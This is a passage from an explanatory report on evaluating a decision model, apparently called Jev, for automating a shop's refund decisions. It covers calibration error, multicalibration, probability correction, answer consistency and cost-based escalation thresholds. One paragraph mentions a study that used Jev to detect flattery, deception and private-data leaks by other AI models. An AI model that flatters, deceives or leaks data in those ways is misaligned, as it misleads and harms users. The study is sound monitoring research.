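| In Portuguese | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| All others | 5,700 | 97.9% | 120 |
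| Total | 6,000 | 97% | 180 |

Portuguese requests make up one twentieth of the total but produce a third of the errors. At 50 euros each, these 60 errors cost 3,000 euros a month, while having an employee read all 300 Portuguese requests would cost 1,500. For the other requests, errors cost an average of about 1 euro per request, far less than the 5 euros for a review. If the shop relied on the overall average of 97%, it would automate both groups.

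Evaluations of decision models have also found that calibration can look good on pooled data but be much worse within single benchmarks. Most report the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by their stated probability and averages the gap between probability and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used Jev to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including flattery, deception and leaks of private data. Jev's calibration error was only 0.047 when the benchmarks were pooled, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples inflate this measure, but even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of only about 0.074 on the same benchmarks. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the error was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

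Jev ranked the cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but the overall level of its probabilities was off. Within a benchmark, its average probability missed the actual share of failures by a median of 0.125. Such errors can cancel out when benchmarks are pooled. If a model gives an average of 0.30 on two equally large benchmarks where the true shares are 15% and 45%, its average is correct for the pool but off by 15 percentage points on each benchmark. Molas's argument predicts this kind of failure. Guo and colleagues tried to correct it without labels by estimating each benchmark's base rate from Jev's outputs, but the detections got worse.

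Brom sorted Portuguese commands to a voice assistant by subject. Fitting a single temperature on 1,000 commands reduced the calibration error of Laya's multilingual version from 0.110 to 0.045 on another 1,000. But the error was 0.312 for requests about dates and times, and the median across subjects was 0.142. Part of the gap between the per-subject and overall errors comes from the small size of the groups. Jev had an error of 0.020 overall on the same commands and 0.077 on its worst subject, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

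A single correction for all of a model's probabilities may push some of them the wrong way. *TypedBench* (2026) found that the same model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, and recommends a separate correction for each question. Calibration can also vary between datasets. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared eight decision models as judges and found that Solar and Clef were poorly calibrated on one set of prompts and well calibrated on a set about facts, while Kev showed the reverse. Tang and Zheng describe a study of car-crash reports in which Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of the labels applied, against 2.7% according to human coders. When an event is rare, an error of two percentage points can nearly double its estimated frequency.

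### Calibration in many groups at once

Multicalibration is the demand that a model be calibrated in every group on a list, where the groups may overlap. Let $A$ be 1 if the model's decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $C$ be its confidence. Brom writes the condition as

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[A - C \mid X \in G,\; C \in B_b]\,\right| \le \kappa \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ and every confidence bin } B_b,$$

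leaving out combinations with too few cases. In words, the model's average confidence may differ from its accuracy by at most $\kappa$ in each bin of each group. If Portuguese requests with confidence between 0.95 and 1 have an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 80%, the gap is 0.17, and the model fails for any $\kappa$ below that.

The usual repair finds one group and bin with too large a gap, shifts the confidence of those cases by the gap, and repeats until no gap on the list is too large. Here it would lower the confidence for the Portuguese requests from about 0.97 to about 0.80, so a program with a threshold of 0.90 would send most of them to an employee. Shifting a share $\mu$ of all cases by a gap $g$ lowers the squared error by $\mu g^2$, so each repair improves the model and the process has to stop.

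According to a 2018 result by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which Roth and Tolbert summarise, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, because one label counts for every group its case belongs to. It grows much faster as the rarest group gets rarer. Estimating an accuracy near 95% to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 300 labels. To get 300 Portuguese requests from a random sample, the shop would have to label 6,000 requests. That would cost 30,000 euros, as much as automation was supposed to save in a month. Selecting 300 Portuguese requests directly would cost 1,500 euros, but the shop would then have to weight them back to their true share when calculating an overall figure.

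Splitting each group into bins multiplies the labelling cost again. Five bins with 300 labels each would cost 7,500 euros for the Portuguese requests alone. A shop with a single threshold can reasonably measure only the accuracy of the accepted cases in each group, which amounts to one bin. Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that research on multicalibration is mostly theoretical and that some medical researchers dismiss calibration for every combination of patient features as "utopic". Other medical researchers still test for it to find badly served groups, without requiring a model to pass everywhere. A shop of this size can probably afford no more than that kind of testing.

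### Choosing the groups before seeing the results

The order matters because an analyst who checks enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. If the analyst tests 40 groups at the usual 5% level and the model is equally good in all of them, about two will still look worse than average. An operator who wants to automate can likewise keep trying different divisions until every group happens to look fine.

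Guo and colleagues measured this effect when they compared wordings for their questions to Jev. They selected the best wording on half the items and scored it on the other half, which gave a median AUROC gain of 0.006 over a generic question. Selecting and scoring on the same items would have overstated the result by 0.008, more than the gain itself.

The list of groups should therefore come from what the shop knew before it tested the model. A group may need separating because errors in it have different consequences, because its base rate is different (for instance, one type of claim attracts more fraud), or because the model may read its material less well, such as another language or a scanned form. The program must be able to recognise the group when the request arrives, so the shop can use "customers who say the parcel was empty" but not "customers who were lying".

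A group also needs enough cases. The shop receives about 40 requests a month for gift cards, so collecting 300 labels would take more than seven months. The shop can group these requests with those for a similar product, if there is one, or leave them to an employee for 200 euros a month. The table shows a list the shop might write; the shares are invented.

| Group | Share of requests | Reason to separate it | Plan |
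|---|---|---|---|
| In Portuguese | 5% | The model may read the language less well | Label 300 accepted cases |
| Goods above 200 euros | 10% | An error costs more | Label 300 accepted cases |
| Parcel reported empty | 6% | False claims may be more common | Label 300 accepted cases |
| Gift cards | 0.4% | Too few cases to test | An employee decides all of them |
| All other requests | About 80% | | Label 300 accepted cases |

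The 1,200 labels cost 6,000 euros, or slightly less if some cases belong to two groups. The shop should write a minimum accuracy next to the list and return a group's cases to an employee if accuracy falls below it. It should also review the list when its products or customers change.

The shop will discover some groups only later. An employee may notice that many errors involve orders paid with vouchers, or the shop may run a second model and find, as in Roth and Tolbert's method, a type of request on which the two disagree. In either case, the shop has to label new cases from the group to find out whether the model is worse there, because the cases that led it to the group cannot also confirm this.

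## Testing the model's probabilities on the task

To find out whether the model's probabilities match employees' decisions, the shop draws 1,000 refund requests at random from a recent month. Employees decide each one without seeing the model's answer, which costs 5,000 euros. The shop then splits the requests at random into halves. It uses one half, the calibration sample, to correct the probabilities and the other, the test sample, only to measure them.

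The wording of the question and the options has to be final before the test. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) wrote one template for each of 37 public datasets, tried it on 20 examples and did not change it afterwards. If the shop rewords its question after seeing the results, it needs new labels to test the final wording.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

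The table shows invented results for the test sample. In them, the model is less well calibrated than in the coat example, and its confidence takes only four values.

| Confidence | Requests | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 291 | 97% | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 82 | 82% | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 29 | 58% | 0.02 |
| All | 500 | 437 | 87.4% | |

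A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All four points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident. For this sample, the expected calibration error (ECE) is:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{300 \times 0.02 + 100 \times 0.08 + 50 \times 0.10 + 50 \times 0.02}{500} = 0.04$$

With real confidences, analysts usually use 10 or 15 equal-width bins. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.02 by chance on samples like this one.

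A model that gave every request a confidence of 0.874 would be as unhelpful as the flat model described earlier, yet its ECE on this sample would be zero. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), does separate the two models. Lower is better, and the shop's model scores 0.095 while the constant model scores 0.110. Only 0.003 of the 0.095 comes from the gaps in the table. The rest arises because every group contains both right and wrong answers, which correcting the probabilities can't change. Some studies add up the squared differences for all the options, which gives larger numbers, so Brier scores from two studies may not be comparable.

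The model's AUROC, a measure of ranking ability, is 0.80 on this sample. Brom measured AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96 for Jev and several versions of Laya.

Finally, someone should read the nine wrong answers at 0.99, because no sensible threshold would catch them. Some may turn out to be the employee's mistakes. If four are, the model's accuracy at 0.99 rises from 97% to 98.3%. But the shop then has to reread some of the 291 "right" answers as well, since the employee and the model may have made the same mistake there, and rereading only the disagreements can only raise the model's measured accuracy.

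### Correcting the probabilities

Temperature scaling means choosing the temperature, $T$, at which the probabilities best fit the labels in the calibration sample. Jev doesn't return its scores, but the logarithms of its probabilities work equally well. With two options, the method divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$. A confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, whose logarithm is 4.60. If the best value of $T$ is 1.3, dividing gives 3.53, or a probability of 0.97.

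| Confidence before | Confidence after, $T$ = 1.3 | Observed accuracy in the test sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 58% |

On the shop's test sample, the correction lowers the ECE from 0.04 to 0.01, which is no more than chance would produce. The Brier score falls only from 0.095 to 0.093, and the AUROC stays at 0.80 because the correction doesn't change the order of the requests. But the correction does affect decisions, because a threshold of 0.90 now accepts 300 of the 500 requests with an accuracy of 97%, whereas before it would have accepted 400 with an accuracy of 93%.

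A temperature can't repair a wrong base rate, because it only moves probabilities towards or away from an even split. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, describe a case where this matters. MedJev, an open decision model for medicine, estimated an average risk of death in hospital of 31% for patients of whom 2.6% died. It ranked the patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its ECE was 0.286. Correcting this takes a second parameter that shifts every probability in the same direction, a method called Platt scaling:

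$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = −2.8, for example, a risk of 0.31 becomes 0.027. Platt scaling reduced MedJev's ECE for mortality to 0.007 without changing the ranking.

It is less clear how many labels this takes. In their summary, Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to using 50 to 200 labelled patients. Their results by sample size show an ECE of about 0.03 for mortality with 50 labels, and between 0.014 and 0.064 across the yes/no outcomes with 200. But a sample of 50 patients contains only one or two deaths, and a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.026. For rare events, 50 labels are therefore too few to show that the corrected probabilities are useful. This is less of a problem for the shop, because both of its answers are common.

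A correction is only known to work on the kind of case it was fitted on. Lee and colleagues also fitted a temperature on medical examination questions and applied it to difficult diagnoses, where it increased the ECE from 0.071 to 0.112. In *Beveridge*, a report on a family of open decision models, Jothi (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each type of question. For one model, the temperatures were 1.5 for yes/no questions, 1.2 for choices and 1.0 for ratings.

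### Results on public tasks

Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests, for less than 10 dollars, on tasks from sorting news to judging contract terms. They found that Jev was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, with an ECE of 0.028 over 279,925 pooled answers and a median ECE of 0.028 across 22 datasets. But it was overconfident on 20 of the 22, especially on those it often got wrong. On a set of messages labelled by emotion, for instance, it was right 58.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.279.

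Yes/no questions gave different results. On eight datasets with one such question per text, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while the true share was 0.518. But when Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels for each text, such as whether a comment expressed each of 28 emotions, the average was 0.209 and the true share was 0.041. Jev answers each question separately, so nothing in its input indicates that only one or two emotions usually apply. A shop that asks ten yes/no questions about every request should therefore test each one.

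Jev's confidence was still useful for choosing which answers to accept. On a set of bank customers' queries, Jev chose the right topic out of 77 for 79.7% of all queries and for 96.3% of the half where it was most confident. On the messages about emotions, it was right on only 73.3% of the most confident half.

Jev's high probabilities were much less reliable when Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, asked it whether a passage answered a search query. They gave Jev the instructions that human assessors had used and compared its probabilities with the assessors' judgements on 2,786 query-passage pairs. The assessors had judged only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 to be relevant. Zhuang and colleagues then fitted a Platt correction on 2,257 pairs from an earlier year's competition, which had used a different collection of texts.

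| Measure on the 2,786 pairs | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.211 | 0.100 |
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.147 |
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.861 |

The correction removed about half of the calibration error, but the corrected probabilities were still somewhat too high near the top of the scale, where an operator would put a threshold. The same correction did worse on four collections from other fields, such as news and COVID-19 research, where Jev's average ECE rose from 0.175 to 0.206.

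In medicine, the results depended heavily on how difficult the questions were. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI that had to state its probabilities as text.

| | Examination questions (1,373) | Difficult diagnoses (915) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 59.8% |
| ECE | 0.063 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | 0.845 | 0.645 |
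| Share of answers at 0.9 or more | 52.9% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 93.4% | 75.9% |

On the difficult diagnoses, Jev was wrong about once in four times even when its probability was at least 0.9. Recalibration would correct those probabilities to about 0.76, but that would not help an operator who needs 95% accuracy. On the examination questions, Jev was much better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, whose ECE was 0.146, but this brought no practical advantage. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho accepted about half of each model's answers, GPT-6 Sol was right on 94.2% and Jev on 93.9%. GPT-6 Sol made fewer errors overall, and a threshold chosen on labelled data makes up for poor calibration.

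The examination questions included 162 whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", and Jev chose that option for only 17 of them (10.5%). GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6%. Of 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist, Jev gave a medical answer to 52. When Jev did choose "I don't know", it was right 17 times out of 18. The shop's model may also rarely choose its third option, "the file does not settle this", when it should. The shop can easily test this by deleting the order record from 100 requests and counting how often the model chooses the option.

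An answer with a probability of 1.00 can still be wrong. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Jev 1.13 on 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets. Jev gave its chosen answer a probability of 1.00 in 1,819 cases, and 102 of those answers (5.6%) were wrong. In the relevance test, Jev's probability was exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 pairs, and its answer differed from the human assessor's on 158 of them.

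Public benchmarks may also overstate the accuracy of a model that has seen the questions in training. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, but Deußer and colleagues found that Jev was right on 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and on 91.3% of the others. Two open language models did clearly worse on the calculations, as expected. They consider the most plausible explanation to be that Jev saw the questions in training, though they can't confirm it without the training data. Testing on requests from the shop's own customers avoids this problem.

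### Checking that the same question gets the same answer

The caller of a decision model writes the question and the options, and changes to them that should make no difference can alter the answer. The caller can test many of these changes without labels. If the model answers two versions of the same request differently, at least one answer is wrong. Its error rate, averaged over the two versions, is therefore at least half the share of requests on which the answers differ. At Jev's price, the shop could run such a test on a month of requests for less than a dollar.

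**Option names.** A model may respond to an option's name and ignore its definition. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* describes a test in which the names "yes" and "no" were swapped but their definitions were not. Tang and Zheng report that Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, although every answer was still a valid option. In the same test, Laya's decisions flipped in 76.9% of cases, compared with 19.5% for an open model that averages over the name and the whole definition. Neutral names do less harm. When Du and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with numbers, 3% to 4% of Jev's decisions changed. The shop's option names agree with their definitions, but the shop may define "refuse" as "refuse unless the carrier caused the delay". If the model mostly follows the name, it will miss the exception. Replacing "grant" and "refuse" with "option 1" and "option 2" would show whether the definitions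 have any effect.

**Order.** In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 1,700 difficult questions with the options in eight different orders. Of the answers that were right in the original order, 27% to 28% were wrong in at least one of the other seven. Accuracy still stayed near 50%, varying by less than two percentage points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled. For example, reversing the options for Jev 1.14 made 113 right answers wrong and 120 wrong answers right.

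The effect depends on the questions. That one reversal changed 24% of Jev's choices, while reordering the options in Du and colleagues' medical cases changed about 6%. Song and colleagues found more changes on harder questions, and more on legal questions with 32 options than on those with four. The shop has few options and mostly simple cases, so it may see a lower figure. It should still check its accepted requests separately, because nobody reads those.

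**Wording and type of question.** Zhuang and colleagues tried eight versions of their relevance question, including a paraphrase and a plain yes/no question. Before correction, Jev's Brier score ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. After a separate Platt correction for each version, the scores ranged from about 0.147 to 0.156. Rewording therefore mostly changed the scale of the probabilities and hardly affected the ranking. An operator who edits the question, even slightly, should refit the correction.

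Du and colleagues also replaced each choice with a series of yes/no questions, one per option ("Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?"), and divided each probability of "yes" by their sum. This changed 7% to 8% of Jev's decisions but hardly affected accuracy. The new probabilities were better at identifying reliable answers. Among the 5% of answers with the highest probability, Jev was right on more than 99%, compared with 94% to 95% for the ordinary choice question. Among the top 25%, the advantage was at most about two and a half points. For another model, D3-27B, the method lowered accuracy on the top 20% from 97.9% to 91.5%, so an operator has to test both forms on the model it intends to use.

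Asking a separate question about each option is also safer when more than one option can be right. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several decision models on lists with at least two correct options. The most probable correct option received 55 to 74 percentage points more than the least probable correct option. A low probability in a choice question may therefore only mean that another option was also right.

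**Parts and wholes.** In the earlier example, the model gave 0.95 to each of three conditions for a refund, so the probability that all three hold must be between 0.85 and 0.95. If the model gives 0.60 when the shop asks about all three at once, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Brom cites a study in which both Jev and the English version of Laya gave inconsistent answers when a decision was split up this way. The test can't show which number is wrong, so the shop still needs labels to choose between asking about the conditions separately and asking about them together.

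Jev can give different answers to identical requests. Tang and Zheng mention a study in which 4 of 510 labels changed on a second run. On Song and colleagues' harder questions, Jev chose the same option in all eight identical requests only about 84% of the time. Only 54% to 55% of those unanimous answers were right, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Repetition changes little for most requests. When Zhuang and colleagues repeated 300 of their questions three times, the probabilities moved by an average of 0.01. A change that small can still move a request across a threshold, so the shop should store the reply it acted on because it may not be able to reproduce it later.

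**Rounding.** Jev returns probabilities with two decimals, so a threshold of 0.995 accepts the same cases as a threshold of 1.00. According to Tang and Zheng, one study of 2.4 million yes/no answers found no probability below 0.01, so the estimates can't show how likely an event is if it is rarer than 1 in 100.

Rounding also causes problems in formulas that use logarithms, because the odds of a probability of 1 are infinite. The analyst has to replace 1.00 with a slightly smaller number, and the corrected confidence depends on which number they choose. With $T$ = 1.3, the corrected confidence is 0.98 if they use 0.995 and 0.99998 if they use 0.999999. Zhuang and colleagues used 0.999999 and calculated the log loss, a score that adds the logarithm of $1/p$ when an outcome given probability $p$ occurs. Jev's log loss was 1.315, much worse than the 0.783 of an older language model. But 0.78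 of the 1.315 came from the 158 pairs on which Jev gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and was wrong. With 0.995 in place of 1.00, those pairs would contribute only 0.30.

### Comparing with simpler models

Good test results do not show that the shop needs a decision model, because an ordinary language model's scores for the option letters also yield probabilities. Deußer and colleagues obtained probabilities this way from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the same requests. Jev did better on 27 of the 37 datasets and worse on 9, but the average ECE was practically the same, at 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B was much worse, at 0.184. The most confident half of Qwen's answers was almost as accurate as Jev's on three of four datasets examined and slightly more accurate on the fourth.

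Such a comparison can't separate the effect of the method of producing the probabilities from the effects of the model's size and training. Tang and Zheng found a better-controlled experiment, in which researchers trained the same base model on the same data with two kinds of output, a special decision layer and the ordinary letter scores. Both reached 76.1% accuracy. The label probabilities of a good open model are therefore a serious alternative for an operator, and a vendor can't change them without notice.

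The other obvious alternative is a small classifier trained on the shop's own cases, but the number of labels it needs varies greatly. Brom trained Laya further on labelled examples from four fields. In three of them, Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labels to do about as well as Jev. In the fourth, judging the truth of political statements, no number Brom tried was enough. Lee and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on hospital records. With 100 to 200 labels, it ranked emergency patients by their likelihood of admission as well as MedJev did, and with 1,000 it was clearly better. But it did not match MedJev in predicting deaths with any number of labels they tried. Local habits affect admissions more than deaths, which may be why local data helped more with admissions.

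Jothi reports that a trained model with 0.4 billion parameters answered 93.0% of questions about business documents correctly, compared with 87.9% for Jev. The trained model could also decide 76% of the questions on its own with 95% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because Jothi's own programs generated the test documents and some of the training documents, though in different formats. The shop's employees have already decided thousands of refund requests, an advantage most of these researchers lacked. The shop can train a small classifier on those decisions without extra labelling, as long as the policy hasn't changed and the 500 test requests stay out of the training data.

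### A checklist for published tests

An operator reading a vendor's or a researcher's evaluation needs to know which of these tests it includes. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers, drew up a list of 14 items from the weaknesses they found, and counted how many of the papers that evaluate a model met each item. The totals differ from item to item because not every item applies to every paper and some papers were unclear.

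| The paper should report | Papers that did |
|---|---|
| A comparison with an ordinary language model's label probabilities | 5 of 26 |
| A comparison with a cheap text-writing model, if doubtful cases go to another model | 1 of 5 |
| A comparison with a model trained for the task, if there are enough labels | 7 of 13 |
| How far apart different models score on the test | Not counted |
| Whether decisions survive repetition, reordering or rewording | 17 of 26 |
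| Whether decisions survive a change of option names | 1 of 27 |
| Where the texts and labels come from | Not counted |
| The exact model version and date | Not counted |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| Any choices made after seeing the test data | Not counted |
| Calibration, if the paper uses the probabilities or calls them calibrated | 13 of 17 |
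| Accuracy among the most confident answers, task by task | Not counted |
| Thresholds fixed in advance or fitted on separate data | 7 of 7 |
| Speed with and without stored answers to repeated requests | 3 of 20 |

The fourth item is easy to overlook. A test can't show that two models are equally good if nearly every strong model gets almost every answer right. Some papers reported that Jev equalled a much larger model on tests like this. One such test had 20 scientific choices, each repeated five times, and five other model configurations also got every answer right.

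The counts show what the papers reported, not how well they did it. A paper could meet the calibration item by calculating an ECE from a handful of answers. "7 of 7" also sounds better than it is, because it excludes three papers that didn't explain their thresholds clearly enough to be included.

All 28 papers appeared within nine days of Jev's release, and Tang and Zheng call their review an early map. Nearly all the papers about Jev tested the same version. The search covered a single preprint server, so it missed most of what companies learned from using the model. Tang and Zheng used language models to extract the data, with a second pass to check the figures, and several items required judgement. The counts are therefore a poor guide to current research. Several gaps have since narrowed. Deußer and colleagues included label probabilities, and Song and colleagues reordered the options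 in tests of two versions of Jev and twelve imitations.

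## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and review

The shop now knows how often the model is right at each level of confidence. To choose a threshold, it also needs the cost of a wrong automatic decision, $C_e$, and the cost of a review, $C_r$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, acting on it costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average. Sending the request to an employee costs $C_r$, provided the employee is always right. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

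$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If an error costs 50 euros and a review costs 5, the threshold for acting without review is a confidence of 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. Acting at a confidence of 0.97 costs 1.50 euros on average, which is less than the review, while acting at 0.80 costs 10 euros, which is more. This way of setting the threshold is called Chow's rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that it gives the lowest expected cost of any threshold if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

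The right threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of error, so a threshold of 0.95 or 0.99 chosen out of habit is right only by chance. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) similarly criticize policy-makers for borrowing the 5% significance level from science, because that level stays fixed whatever the costs are.

The table scales the shop's test results up to a month of 10,000 requests.

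| Policy | Reviews | Errors | Monthly cost, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 1,260 | 63,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Threshold 0.90, probabilities as returned | 2,000 | 540 | 37,000 |
| Threshold 0.90, probabilities corrected | 4,000 | 180 | 29,000 |

Correcting the probabilities saves 8,000 euros a month, although it barely changed the Brier score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju explain that if a model overstates every probability by 0.05, a threshold of 0.90 works like one of 0.85, and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

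Cost is also a better basis than accuracy for comparing models in workflows that send doubtful cases to people, as Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*. The shop's model is right on 87.4% of requests and costs 2.90 euros per request. A flat model, like the one described earlier, would cost 5 euros per request even if it were right on 90%.

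To forecast the cost of a threshold from the probabilities alone, the shop needs them to be right on average among the accepted requests, not just across all requests. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues show this in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* for forecasts of quantities such as a patient's length of stay. A forecaster that was calibrated on average underestimated the cost of some thresholds and overestimated the cost of others.

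The program should apply the threshold itself, which takes one line of code, because language models are erratic when asked to decide whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was and asked whether to act on it. Two escalated half the time when accuracy was about 54%, while four escalated half the time only when it was 91% or more. When Qwen3.5-9B was told that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, it made the cheaper choice in 63.9% of cases, up from 62.0%. Extra reasoning raised this to 78.8%, and training on worked cost calculations raised it to 100%.

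### The rule on real decisions

Brom tested the rule on 1,000 Portuguese voice commands, with an error costing as much as ten reviews, as in the shop. With Jev and the formula's threshold of 0.90, the average cost per command was 0.248 reviews, compared with 1.00 for reviewing everything. A threshold fitted on another 1,000 labelled commands lowered the cost only to 0.234, so the formula did almost as well as fitting.

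The multilingual version of Laya, whose probabilities were too high, cost 0.99 at the same threshold, barely less than reviewing everything. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.79. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, the model cost 3.04 per command before scaling and 1.28 after, so even the scaled model was worse than reviewing everything. Fitting the threshold directly isn't always safer than using the formula. At the same error cost, a version of Laya trained on such commands cost 0.59 with the formula and 0.90 with a fitted threshold, which depended on a handful of errors.

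Some developers instead choose the threshold that maximises F1, a score that combines two error rates but does not account for how serious each error is. For Jev, that threshold accepted 97.2% of the commands, 39 of them wrongly. If each error counts as ten reviews, the total is about 0.42 reviews per command, compared with 0.248 at the formula's threshold.

Brom also measured how many additional reviews it took to avoid one error as coverage fell. In the shop, each avoided error would save 50 euros.

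| Coverage falls from | Jev | Cost in the shop | Laya, trained on such commands | Cost in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 90% | about 3 reviews | 15 euros | about 5 reviews | 25 euros |
| 90% to 80% | about 6 reviews | 30 euros | about 25 reviews | 125 euros |

The first 100 reviews caught 32 of Jev's 53 errors and 19 of Laya's 27. At the shop's prices, both steps would be worth paying for with Jev, but the second would not be with the trained Laya, because so few errors were left to find. These comparisons use averages over each step, and the last few reviews in a step usually cost more per avoided error than the first few.

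### Reviewers who make mistakes

If a share $r$ of escalated requests is still decided wrongly after review, escalating costs $C_r + r\,C_e$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e} - r.$$

With a residual error of 4%, the shop's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.86, so less reliable reviewers justify more automation. Reviewing all 10,000 requests would now be the most expensive option, at 70,000 euros compared with 63,000 for accepting everything. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, observes that decision-makers often assume a layer of human oversight is a "safe harbor", an assumption that fails in this example.

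A single figure for $r$ is also too simple, because employees probably err most on the requests that are hard for the model too. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of requests at a confidence of 0.60, and employees are wrong on 30% of the same requests. Review then saves 5 euros per request, which only covers its cost. If the reviewer approves whatever the model suggests, review adds cost without preventing any errors, whatever the model's confidence. And if an error costs no more than two reviews, a choice between two options never needs a review, because the more probable option has a probability of at least 0.5 and the expected cost of error is therefore no more than the cost of one review.

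Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied 541,621 reviews of automatic bookkeeping entries at Docyt, the company they work for. Reviewers confirmed the model's entry 71% of the time. A correction "survived" if no other reviewer later overturned it. Sinha and Pandey took reviewer-client pairs in which the reviewer rarely changed their own decisions, and split them at a survival rate of 85%. In the higher group of 1,211 pairs, 99.2% of corrections survived, compared with only 5.2% in the lower group of 577. The split made some gap inevitable, but not one this large.

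The poor reviewers were fast and consistent, and a score based on such behaviour ranked them above the good ones. A manager would have to check reviewers' decisions to tell the two groups apart. Experience did not help identify the poor reviewers either, since between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived whether a reviewer had worked for a client for one week or more than sixteen. These high rates also suggest that the poor pairs made only a small share of all corrections. Survival is an imperfect measure, because a wrong correction also survives if nobody looks at it again.

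The shop can estimate $r$ by having a second experienced employee decide some of the escalated requests again, with plenty of time and without seeing the first decision.

### What the reviewer knows and the model does not

Brom proves that Chow's rule has the lowest expected cost among all rules that use only a calibrated confidence. A rule that uses more information can do better. Suppose 100 requests have a confidence of 0.92, and 92 of the answers are right. The order record is incomplete for 20 of these requests, and only 16 of those 20 answers are right.

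| Policy for the 100 requests | Reviews | Errors | Cost, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all, as Chow's rule requires | 0 | 8 | 400 |
| Review all | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Review only those with an incomplete record | 20 | 4 | 300 |

Jessica (2024), in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, argues that someone who has only a calibrated probability can do no better than treat it as the true probability. But firms usually keep an expert involved because they expect the expert to know something the model doesn't, and calibration on the model's information doesn't tell the expert how to combine the prediction with that additional knowledge.

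Whether a request is worth escalating depends on what an employee can find out, as well as on the model's confidence. Suppose a shop's model has a confidence of 0.85 on two requests. One depends on where a parcel was on a certain day, which an employee can look up. The other depends on whether a scuff in a photo counts as wear, and the employee would also be guessing. After paying for the employee's time, review is worth 2.50 euros on the first request and nothing on the second, but a threshold on the model's confidence treats them the same. The shop could escalate by type of request, or add the tracking data to the order record so that the model can use it too.

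Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose testing whether experts add information by looking at cases the model can't distinguish. If an expert's judgements still predict the outcome within such a group, the expert must be using information the model lacks. To test its employees this way, the shop would need an independent outcome, such as the carrier's findings, because an employee's decision isn't evidence of its own accuracy.

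The employee can also consider the model's answer instead of starting from scratch. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes teams that combine the human's and the model's predictions from teams that delegate each case to one member. Combining them uses all the evidence, but the employee may repeat the model's mistakes, so the shop should measure $r$ under whichever arrangement it uses.

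### When the second judge repeats the first one's errors

A larger language model is a cheaper second judge than an employee. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* describes a system in which a small model passes doubtful cases to a larger one, and any that remain doubtful go to a human expert. Tang and Zheng found that such arrangements often save money, but that the benefit depends on the two judges making different errors. In one study, Jev and GPT-6 together scored 92.5 as a judge, compared with 93.1 for GPT-6 alone, and cost 57% as much.

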